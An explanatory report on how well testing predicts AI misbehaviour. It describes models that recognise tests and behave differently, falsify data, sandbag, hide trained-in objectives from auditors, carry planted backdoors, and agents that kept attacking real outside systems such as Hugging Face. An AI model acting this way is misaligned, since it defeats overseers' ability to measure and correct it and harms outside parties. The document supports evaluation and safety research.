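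Outsiders can't use ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Researchers collected them by offering people free access to older OpenAI models in return for permission to publish their chats. The OpenAI team replayed 100,000 of these conversations with its newer models. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when the team used recent private conversations. In 63.9% of cases, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often, compared with 50% for guessing.

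Replaying old conversations predicted misbehaviour surprisingly well. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) note in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that about two-thirds of the conversations they used had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Even so, replaying them with GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking at about its real rate. Across five models, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.65, and 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate.

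An outsider usually can't see a model's private reasoning either, which makes some dishonesty harder to detect. Hiding this reasoning from the graders raised the average error for the misalignment categories from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, which could be due to chance. But for one category, concealing uncertainty, Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled.

WildChat was least useful for predicting behaviours involving tools and long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll reported errors about 37 times as large for these categories as for the rest. This seems inconsistent with their average error of 3.6 for all the misalignment categories, most of which belong to this group, so the two figures probably average the errors differently. Either way, an outsider who wants to forecast how an agent will behave needs better data than old chats.

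Researchers can also use public conversations to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two rankings of these models were almost the same. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that WildChat may pick up a general tendency that also shows in serious situations, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults. If the second explanation is right, the agreement is little evidence about rare, serious failures. They also acknowledge that GPT-5.4 may favour models from OpenAI, its developer.

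### Who can make these forecasts

A developer with recent private conversations can now, with effort, predict the rates of many common kinds of misbehaviour in chat, usually to within a factor of two or three. This requires the new model to be similar to the last one and used in similar ways. OpenAI puts the lowest rate that can be predicted at about 1 in 200,000 messages. The developer must also allow for an occasional very large error, at least until later forecasts show that the improved software prevents such errors.

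An outsider with WildChat can find out roughly which kinds of misbehaviour are common, and has a somewhat better than even chance of telling which of two models is worse. The retailer is better placed than most outsiders if it has records from an earlier assistant, because it could replay them with the new model and a copy of its order database. If the true rate of forbidden refunds is 10 per 100,000 conversations, replaying 100,000 would produce about 10, enough to estimate the rate with a standard error of about a third of its value. A retailer launching its first assistant would have only conversations with human staff, and customers may write differently to a machine.

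OpenAI's own staff produced all of these results, using the company's own data. Press coverage has not been very critical. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 92% and 54% but left out the 21-fold error and the failure to beat the no-change guess. In November 2026 the research organisation Transluce announced a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff will examine how well those evaluations capture behaviours such as deception. OpenAI still uses deployment simulation and lists it among its current methods in *How we measure alignment* (2026).

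Replaying conversations can easily miss very rare failures. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of a million has only about a 10% chance of containing one, yet the retailer, with 10 million conversations a month, would see one a month on average. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards, much as importance sampling does for a model's replies.

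Old conversations also contain only what people asked of old models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks. When some of the company's staff began using it, it failed in new ways that existing evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI suspended access while it built new tests and monitoring. A replay will have similar gaps if customers give a new model work they would never have given the old one.

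## What tests miss and what they change

A retailer whose assistant has passed every test will be inclined to conclude that it will behave well with customers. That follows only if four other things are true:

1. The tests resemble real use.
2. The model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use.
3. The testers drew out everything the model can do.
4. The testers looked for the right things.

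Bengio and colleagues give reasons to doubt all four. As a result, they say, a system's performance in tests before release doesn't reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. They call this the *evaluation gap*. They also think reliable testing became harder during 2025, because models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in the tests.

### Whether the tests resemble use

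A benchmark may not measure what its name suggests. Models can answer multiple-choice questions correctly by using shortcuts, which inflates their scores. Even a sound benchmark can miss a change that matters to users. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The warmer models made errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. A retailer might well ask for a warmer assistant, and it would not learn about these side effects from benchmark scores.

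Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request can also change a model's reply. Some models that refuse a harmful request will answer it when the user puts it in the past tense, so a test that contains only the original wording will make them look safer than they are.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, a 2024 paper on how developers could argue that a model is safe, says that tests can never match real use completely. It predicts that the gap will grow as systems take on more complex work, because long tasks involving other people are expensive to imitate. Some abilities might appear only when a system interacts with millions of people and with other AI systems.

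A mismatch can also make a model look worse than it is, as Hsu and Arnesen found with agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of whether a model will break into computers outside its task. The rate of break-ins could be over 100 times lower when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. A retailer that builds its own software around the same model can't count on the lower rate.

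Other industries have improved their tests by learning from failures after release. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) gives the example of a US database of medical device incidents, which revealed failures that depended on patients' race. Health officials then wrote new guidance on which groups device makers should include in earlier trials. Similarly, the retailer could add its assistant's worst real conversations to the tests for the next version.

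### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that somebody is testing it, which may change how it behaves. Testers usually measure it by having a second model search the first model's private reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test". Their figures leave out any awareness the model doesn't put into words.

Outside testers now often find it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception and sabotage. 新智元's *瞒不住了！Claude逃出沙箱，GPT-6装乖被抓，顶尖学者纷纷警告* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports a Chinese safety firm's tests of a DeepSeek model.

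| Model | Kind of test | Share of runs showing awareness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's deception and sabotage scenarios | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same, with the same reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same, with maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Tasks with an obvious safety conflict | 77–95% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Tasks that looked like ordinary engineering or research | 25–67% |

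The DeepSeek results suggest that testers can reduce a model's awareness of being tested by making the test look like everyday work, though awareness remained common even then. When OpenAI replayed its own staff's coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of them.

A model can become more aware of being tested during training even if nobody trains it to. In March 2026 OpenAI published a study of an early stage in the training of its model o3, before any safety training. The model was learning to solve difficult problems, and the training included none of the tests of good conduct that the researchers later gave it. Yet the share of those tests in which its reasoning mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers suspect that thinking about how somebody will grade an answer helps a model get a high grade.

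Later safety training sometimes made a model's reasoning about graders or oversight disappear. In one test of whether a model will falsify records to avoid a penalty, the early version of o3 reasoned this way in 54.9% of runs and misbehaved in 95.2%. In the released version, the figures were 2.7% and 0.7%. The researchers couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned to stop writing down its thoughts about being graded.

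Awareness can bias a test in either direction. A model may behave better because it expects somebody to check its work, or worse because it believes that nothing in the test is real. Suppose it recognises the test in a share a of runs and misbehaves at a rate r₁ in those runs and r₂ in the others. The testers will then measure:

a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₂

If the model never suspects a test in real use, the rate that matters is r₂. Take r₂ to be 1%:

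| Share of runs in which it recognises the test | Misbehaviour when it does | Rate the testers measure |
|---|---|---|
| 41.1% | 0% | 0.59% |
| 95% | 0% | 0.05% |
| 41.1% | 5% | 2.64% |

In the first row, the testers underestimate the true rate by a factor of 1.7, which is no worse than OpenAI's typical forecasting error for chat. They underestimate it by a factor of 20 in the second row and overestimate it by a factor of 2.6 in the third. The error therefore depends on how the model responds to a test as well as on how often it recognises one.

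Testers can try to find r₂ by discarding the runs in which the model shows awareness of being tested. OpenAI did this with its replayed coding tasks, and Astra's advantage over the previous model hardly changed. But the method fails if the model recognises a test without saying so. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that evaluation awareness in its model Mythos 5 was significant and "not always verbalized". The remaining runs may also be unrepresentative, since the most serious scenarios are probably the easiest to recognise as tests.

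Developers sometimes decide that test results are too unreliable to use. Anthropic didn't publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios meant to lead a model into blackmail, attempted murder or framing somebody for a crime. According to its explanation, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the model's output often mentioned that it was in a test. Because all the scenarios were variations on three stories, Anthropic expected that the model had also recognised many of them without mentioning it.

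In a simulated research task, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo had only three days for its tests and found that Astra showed high awareness of being tested, so it concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

### Tests that reached real systems

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat real systems as part of a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations during tests of their hacking ability. The company found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, in six of which the models had reached outside systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but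 they did have access because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company.

The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised this in its reasoning and continued anyway. Mythos 5 considered the possibility and noted that its actions would then be unacceptable, but decided that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as evidence that the scene was staged. The newest, an internal research model, stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated cases.

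OpenAI had disclosed a more serious incident nine days earlier. During its cybersecurity tests, several of its models escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's models mostly misjudged their situation, but some of OpenAI's agents noted in their reasoning that they were probably acting outside their task and carried on, while others refused to take part.

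Some OpenAI staff had seen early signs in late May. The people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant those signs were, and the tests resumed. The company hadn't applied its usual monitoring to these tests. It later calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

Companies run such tests to find out what a model can do before it can hurt anyone. In these cases the testing caused harm, so holding back a model's release was not enough to prevent it. Anthropic now thinks test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system its models run in.

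The incidents also changed one of Anthropic's forecasts. When the company released Claude Fable 5.1 later in the year, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low rather than very low", citing its increased uncertainty after the disclosures. It had learned something from the models' behaviour outside the intended test that it had not learned from their scores.

### Drawing out a model's full ability

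A test shows what a model can do in use only if the testers push it about as hard as its users will. Researchers call this elicitation, and it includes finding good instructions, supplying useful tools and allowing enough computing time. If testers give the retailer's assistant one attempt at finding a stranger's address, they learn little about what it might do for a fraudster who tries all week.

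OpenAI's incident shows that a low test score can make a system look safer than it is. The company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the main test involved. Agents that failed at these tasks kept going and tried riskier things, and these tasks made up 93% of those the agents discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they pooled their discoveries, which made them much more capable together than any would have been alone. The agents responsible for most of the activity had also used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning. A tester who had given one agent a modest reasoning budget would probably have seen it fail and recorded nothing alarming.

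Models can also underperform on purpose, as researchers have observed in experiments.

Developers can allow for this uncertainty by assuming that the model has the ability. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Similarly, if a retailer's testers can't establish whether a persistent customer could get the assistant to reveal someone else's address, the retailer can remove the assistant's access to addresses it doesn't need.

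### Problems nobody listed

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when they described bad ideas or harmful plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. The new version had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Without test results to support the testers' concern, OpenAI released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

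Researchers had studied sycophancy for years, and OpenAI's own published rules for its models included avoiding it. OpenAI could have found the behaviour before release with little effort. It has since added tests for sycophancy and said that it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the evidence was only qualitative. This policy will sometimes delay a good model because of a vague concern, but in this case vague concerns predicted the model's behaviour better than the measurements did.

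Other kinds of behaviour have surprised even specialists. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The examples contained nothing else objectionable. But when the researchers asked the trained model ordinary questions unrelated to code, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humanity, gave dangerous advice or praised Nazi leaders. On a set of eight selected questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

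To find the cause, the team changed the stated reason for writing the code. In one version of the training examples, the user asked for insecure code for a computer-security class. The model trained on this version didn't become broadly misaligned, even though the code was the same. The apparent intention behind the code therefore mattered more than the code itself, and somebody who checked only the code could not have told the two cases apart. The team also trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. It behaved normally on other questions unless they contained the phrase, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

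Before publishing, the team gave other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked them to judge how surprising each would be. According to Owain Evans, who led the work, the researchers found the real results highly surprising, particularly the hostility to humans and the praise of Hitler. This survey is better evidence than one done after publication, when many would say they had expected the results.

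The experts surveyed didn't foresee emergent misalignment, but anyone who had put the eight questions to the model could have found it in minutes. Now that researchers know about it, a developer who trains a model on a narrow task can routinely check how it behaves outside that task. A retailer that trains its assistant on old conversations can do the same, since some of those conversations may contain staff misleading customers.

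Red-teamers can look for problems that aren't on any list, because they adapt to what they see. But according to Bengio and colleagues, red-teaming results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they receive, how many rounds they play and which tools they have.

### Estimating how much an audit has missed

Testers can estimate how often new kinds of problem will appear without knowing what those problems will be. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while breaking codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953.

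Suppose auditors read 10,000 transcripts of the assistant at work and sort every problem they find into kinds. Some kinds appear many times, but 12 appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate is that the share of further transcripts showing a kind of problem not yet seen will be:

12 / 10,000 = 0.12%

This follows from comparing each transcript with the other 9,999. Exactly 12 show a kind of problem that is missing from all the others, because those problems appeared only once. If the next transcript is drawn at random from the same source, its chance of showing a new kind of problem should also be about 12 in 10,000.

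The algebra gives the same answer. Let pᵢ be the chance that a transcript shows problem i, and assume that no transcript shows more than one problem. Problem i is absent from all n audited transcripts with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The chance that the next transcript shows an unseen kind is therefore, on average:

U = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

The expected number of kinds that appear exactly once, N₁, is:

E[N₁] = Σ n pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

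Dividing the second line by n nearly gives the first line. The only difference is one factor of (1 − pᵢ) in each term, which is very close to 1 for a rare problem.

For a retailer with 10 million conversations a month, 0.12% is 12,000 conversations with kinds of problem that the auditors never saw. There are probably many such kinds, each rare, because a single kind that common would have appeared about 12 times in the audit. Writing a test for each would therefore be hard.

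Like the rule of three, the estimate assumes that the transcripts are independent random draws from the same mix of conversations as future use, and that the auditors recognise every problem they read. It also assumes that they sort problems consistently. If they count rudeness about parcels and rudeness about refunds as two kinds of problem, more kinds will appear only once, and the estimate will rise.

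Even if all this holds, 12 is a small number, and chance alone could have made it 6 or 18. The estimate also treats all problems alike, whether the assistant misspells a name or reveals an address. It is most useful for deciding whether to read more transcripts. If the auditors read another 10,000 and hardly any kind of problem still appears only once, they have found most of the kinds they would find in transcripts from this source. If new kinds keep turning up at the same rate, the retailer has little reason to think its list is nearly complete.

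### What a deliberate search can find

Auditors can do better than reading random transcripts if they investigate whatever looks odd. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind test at Anthropic of how well this works. The researchers gave a language model a hidden aim, which was to do whatever would earn high scores from the programs that grade its answers in training, even when users wouldn't want it. First they trained it on invented documents describing 52 quirks of these programs, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of the quirks, and it went on to exploit others that it had only read about. They also trained it to avoid admitting its aim.

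Four teams that didn't know the aim then had three days to find it. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. They searched the training data, looked at the model's internal workings and tried to provoke revealing answers. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed.

A retailer renting a model is in the fourth team's position, so the developer may be able to find, with effort, a hidden aim that the retailer can't. Four teams and one model are a small sample, though. The game was also easier than real auditing in one respect, because there was a definite answer and somebody could tell the teams when they had found it, whereas auditors of a new product don't know whether they have missed anything.

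Anthropic later gave the same problem to an AI agent with auditing tools. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single investigation found the hidden aim 13% of the time. When a second agent pooled the findings of many investigations, the success rate rose to 42%. If investigations succeeded independently, ten of them would include at least one success about 75% of the time. The lower rate for pooling suggests that investigations tend to miss the same things, or that the correct answer is hard to tell from the wrong ones.

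*AuditBench* (2026) extended this work to 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country. Tools that worked well by themselves often failed to help when an AI auditor used them in an investigation. AI auditors are cheap enough to run on every new model, unlike human teams, and an automated audit would have revealed OpenAI's calculator hacking before release. But researchers can measure an auditor's success only on behaviours they have planted, and nobody knows how closely these resemble the ones that arise by accident.

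Once a search or an accident reveals a new kind of behaviour, developers can write a test for it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a very difficult or impossible task and checks whether it attacks something outside the task's limits. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its products, and Astra never did.

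The UK's AI Security Institute ran another simulated test on the same theme, giving Astra a hard hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The system card reports that Astra took malicious actions against outsiders in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the outsiders might be simulated, as they were, and the institute couldn't tell how far this explained its actions. OpenAI's score of zero alone would have given a developer no reason to expect either result.

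## Whether a system's behaviour can be proved in advance

Testing covers only the cases somebody tries, so even 30 million conversations without a leak can't rule out that a system will occasionally reveal a customer's address. A proof that it never will would cover every case, including those no tester thought of. Formal verification is the engineering term for this kind of proof about software or hardware.

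A theorem of logic rules out some proofs about how an AI system will behave, but far fewer than several researchers claim. They argue that it puts such proofs out of reach for advanced AI. For real systems, the larger obstacles are the work of finding a proof and the difficulty of stating what it should prove.

### Rice's theorem

The theorem rests on Alan Turing's halting problem, which asks whether a given program with a given input will eventually stop or will run for ever. Suppose somebody had a checker that always answered this correctly. They could then write a second program, called Contrary, which takes the text of any program and does the following:

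1. It asks the checker whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input.
2. If the answer is yes, Contrary runs for ever.
3. If the answer is no, Contrary stops.

When Contrary is given its own text, it runs for ever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will run for ever. The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

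In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost every question about what programs do. He proved that no method can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem does not cover properties of how a program is written, such as its number of lines, which can be counted.

The proof shows that any such method would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. If a checker could tell whether any program will ever grant a forbidden refund, we could use it to find out whether a program T stops on an input I. We would write a new program that first runs T on I and then grants a forbidden refund, and run the checker on it. The new program grants the refund only if T stops, so the checker's result would also show whether T stops.

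Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives the general version. Take any program that has the property and put "first run T on I" in front of it. If T stops, the new program behaves like the original. If T doesn't stop, the new program runs for ever and produces nothing. (If running for ever without producing anything counts as having the property, start with a program that lacks it.)

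### The argument about AI

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this reasoning to superintelligence, a hypothetical system far more intelligent than any person. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An AI system is a program, and harming people is a property of what it does.
2. No method can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will harm people. (The proof is the refund trick with harm in place of the refund.)
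3. A superintelligent system could run any program, on input as complicated as the state of the world.
4. Checking such a system would therefore mean being able to check every program.
5. Containing it means stopping it whenever it would harm people and letting it run otherwise. That needs the impossible check, so nobody can contain it.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) reach a similar result in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* without mentioning superintelligence. They assume that a "judge" already exists, a program that takes an AI model's input and output and checks whether the output is acceptable. Even then, no method can decide for every possible model whether the judge would accept all of the model's outputs.

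*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends the argument to systems that rewrite themselves. Even if such a system is safe today, there is no general way to determine whether it will still be safe after its next change.

### All programs or one program

The argument's weak point is that a particular program can be predictable even if no procedure can predict every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes, which anyone can predict. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement.

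Alfonseca and colleagues try to close this gap in step 3 by arguing that predicting a system that can run any program is as hard as predicting all programs. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and that even a very capable system would have little reason to. A person with pencil and paper can also, in principle, carry out any program, but that doesn't make people unpredictable in principle.

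Step 3 fits some current systems better than others. The retailer's assistant has no tool for running programs that customers send. The network inside it is also limited. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) studied transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and concluded that with realistic precision they are far from being universal computers. That result covers only a single pass through the network, though, and a model that writes out long working and reads it back can do more. A coding agent comes closest to step 3, because it writes and runs its own programs. Its developer can still set a time limit on each program, and running a program for an hour in an isolated copy will show whether it does something within its first hour.

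Step 5 is stricter than safety requires, because the paper defines containment as stopping every harmful program and also allowing every harmless one. A more cautious checker could allow only the programs it can prove harmless and block everything else. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because the checker may block some harmless programs by mistake. The retailer could pay a refund automatically when a simple rule shows that the policy allows it, and send all other requests to staff, although some honest customers would wait longer. Alfonseca and colleagues also accept that approximate methods could make the error rate as small as anyone likes, but not zero, which would satisfy most companies.

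Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects to step 1. Rice's theorem covers only properties that depend on a program's inputs and outputs, and safety may depend on more. For example, a program could write a secret into its memory, where somebody might read it, then erase it and give the same answer as a program that never touched the secret. Timing can also matter, since a self-driving bus that must choose a path within a second is not safe if it finds the right path a minute later. Fox concludes that the theorem doesn't settle whether a general safety checker could exist.

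This is a fair criticism of how people use Rice's theorem, but it doesn't make a general checker possible. The proof based directly on the halting problem still works, unless running for a long time counts as harm in itself. Fox also shows that some properties not covered by Rice's theorem are undecidable.

Bédard proves that for any reliable set of axioms, there is an individual program that runs for ever but can't be proved to do so from those axioms. But a program that nobody has yet settled may still have a proof. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", tiny programs that run for as long as possible before stopping. When they wrote, nobody knew whether about 40 programs with only five internal states would ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all the five-state cases with a computer-checked proof.

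### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that somebody could verify one fixed, finite system at one moment, but argues that a system able to modify itself might become any of infinitely many others, and no method can certify them all. The paper concludes that lasting certification is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because again, something that can't be proved for all systems may still be provable for a particular one. Suppose the retailer's assistant rewrites its own greetings and explanations every week, but every refund has to pass through a small fixed program that the assistant can't alter, which compares the refund with the price of the order. The assistant's behaviour keeps changing, but a single proof about the program shows that no refund will ever exceed the price.

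The example also counts against the paper's claim that a supervisor must be as general as the system it supervises, and therefore just as hard to verify, because the refund program is far simpler than the assistant. But the program protects only against what its programmers wrote it to check for, so it won't detect the assistant revealing an address.

Gumbau Mezquita's more practical point is that verification takes time, so a system that changes itself must either wait for a new certificate after each change or operate without one in the meantime.

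### A finite system with too many cases

Real AI systems are finite. They store each number in a fixed number of bits, and their developers limit how long a conversation can get. In principle, somebody could try every possible input and record what the system does, so its properties are decidable. Melo and colleagues point out that an input of L bits has 2^L possible values:

| Length of input | Possible inputs | Time to try them all at a billion a second |
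|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | about 1 million | a thousandth of a second |
| 50 bits | about 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 100 bits | about 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

The obstacle to proving an assistant's behaviour in advance is the amount of computation required, which depends on whether there is a quicker method than checking every possible input. A hundred bits of input, about 12 characters of ordinary text, can take 2^100 different values. A developer who cites Rice's theorem to claim that its assistant's behaviour is unknowable is giving the wrong reason.

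Sometimes there is. A common building block of neural networks is the ReLU, a node that passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into 0. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, use a small network as an example. It takes a number x, feeds x to one ReLU and −x to another, and subtracts the second result from the first:

output = max(0, x) − max(0, −x)

If x is positive or zero, the output is x − 0 = x. If x is negative, it is 0 − (−x) = x. These two cases prove that the output equals the input for every x, which no number of tests could prove because x can take infinitely many values.

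Each ReLU can be on or off, so a network with n of them has up to 2ⁿ cases to check. Reluplex, the program that Katz's team wrote, avoids checking most of them. It treats the network as a set of equations and searches for a counterexample, which is an input that breaks the rule to be proved. It lets some ReLUs take impossible values, corrects them as it goes, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when it has to. If it shows that no counterexample exists, the rule is proved.

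The team tried the method on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. Each had 300 ReLUs and therefore up to about 10⁹⁰ cases to check. They proved, for example, that a network would always report "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft was far enough away, and would never do so if it was close and on a collision course. Earlier specialised tools had handled only networks with 10 to 20 hidden nodes. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts the method to the convolutional networks often used for images.

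But no known method is fast on every network. Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete. This means that a counterexample is quick to check once found, but every known way of finding one takes exponentially long in the worst case.

Language models are harder still. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, asked whether any input makes a transformer give a particular output. A retailer would face this question if it wanted a proof that no message could get a forbidden refund out of its assistant. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, studied the same question for transformers with a simplified form of attention, the step in which the network decides which earlier words to use. The answers depend heavily on what the network and its inputs are allowed to be:

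| Transformer | Length of input | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Idealised, with unlimited precision | Any | No method works for all of them |
| Idealised, with unlimited precision | Up to a set limit | NP-complete, measured against the limit |
| Fixed number of bits per number (Sälzer and colleagues) | Any | Possible, but the time grows at least exponentially |
| Fixed precision, simplified attention (Bergsträßer and colleagues) | Any | Possible, but the memory grows exponentially and the time probably doubly so |

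The last result, from Bergsträßer and colleagues, is that a transformer of modest size can count up to 2 to the power 2^N, where N grows with the size of the network. The shortest message that triggers a particular output may therefore be about that many symbols long, which is 65,536 for N = 4 and about 10⁷⁷ for N = 8. No customer could send a message of 10⁷⁷ symbols, and a limit on message length rules out these cases.

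With a limit, the problem is NP-complete, like the one Katz's team faced. These results describe worst cases, and the networks people train may be easier to verify. But a network of 300 ReLUs is tiny compared with a language model with billions of weights. Sälzer and colleagues found that the existing methods for verifying transformers were all incomplete, meaning they can fail to confirm a property that holds.

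Testing can't always substitute for a proof. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant flaws that no feasible amount of testing will find.

### Building from parts already proved

If an arbitrary system is too hard to verify, developers can build one that is easier. Melo and colleagues recommend this response to their theorem. They propose starting with a few components proven to have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. Every system built this way also has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems.

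Whether a system will stop is a simple example. A neural network with a finite number of layers always finishes, because each layer performs a fixed amount of calculation. A language model writing a reply might in principle never produce the token that ends it, so developers set a maximum length. An agent that calls the model repeatedly needs its own limit, because it could go on making calls for ever even if each call ends.

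For other properties, the paper suggests a filter, in which the judge checks each output before it leaves the system and replaces any it rejects with a safe default. The complete system's output then always passes the judge's check, even if nobody understands the model inside it. The refund program that compares each refund with the order price is such a filter.

Harmlessness is harder to establish from a system's parts than stopping is. An assistant can harmlessly look up an address for a courier or send a customer a message, but if it does one and then the other, it may tell a stranger where somebody lives. A filter on messages could catch this only if it could identify whose address it was. A strict filter also makes the system less useful. If it sends half of all customers a default reply such as "a member of staff will contact you", the retailer gains little from the assistant.

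### When there is no shortcut

Another argument is that some processes are unpredictable even though they follow simple rules. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) cites Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility. Wolfram holds that the only way to find out what some programs will do is to run them, because no calculation gives the result sooner.

A developer can run the model before release, so a tester can find out how the assistant responds to a message by sending it to a copy. For that message, it doesn't matter that there was no quicker way to find out. Irreducibility becomes a problem when there are too many possible messages to try, or when the message that matters doesn't exist yet.

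It also applies to a process in full detail, but people often want to predict something less detailed. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, whom Yampolskiy quotes, studied cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change colour according to a fixed rule. They found that irreducible processes can be predictable when described in less detail.

The following automaton shows how this can happen. A cell turns black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. Otherwise it turns white. Starting from a random row, the individual cells change colour in an irregular pattern. We can divide the row into blocks of three cells and record only whether each block is completely black. After three steps, a block is completely black exactly when it and the blocks on both sides of it were completely black before. We can therefore work out,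 without simulating individual cells, that a run of 11 black blocks shrinks by two blocks every three steps and disappears after 18 steps.

Similarly, an AI system's overall error rate may be predictable even when its exact replies are not. But the coarse features that can be predicted may not be the ones people care about. For example, the retailer might be able to predict its total spending on refunds but not the one message that would make the assistant reveal an address.

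### What proof can deliver now

Proofs about ordinary software have recently become much easier to produce. Verifying a single operating-system kernel, seL4, once took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with a company called Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. One set of proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

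Nobody has to trust the AI that writes such a proof, because a separate and much simpler program checks every step. The same approach works in pure mathematics. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic uses Claude to formalize proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem* (2026), the original 129-page proof took months to verify, and Claude has now produced a version that a computer can check. Galois, a company that specialises in formal verification, argues in *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* that AI can make formal verification practical on a large scale by automating the slowest parts of the work.

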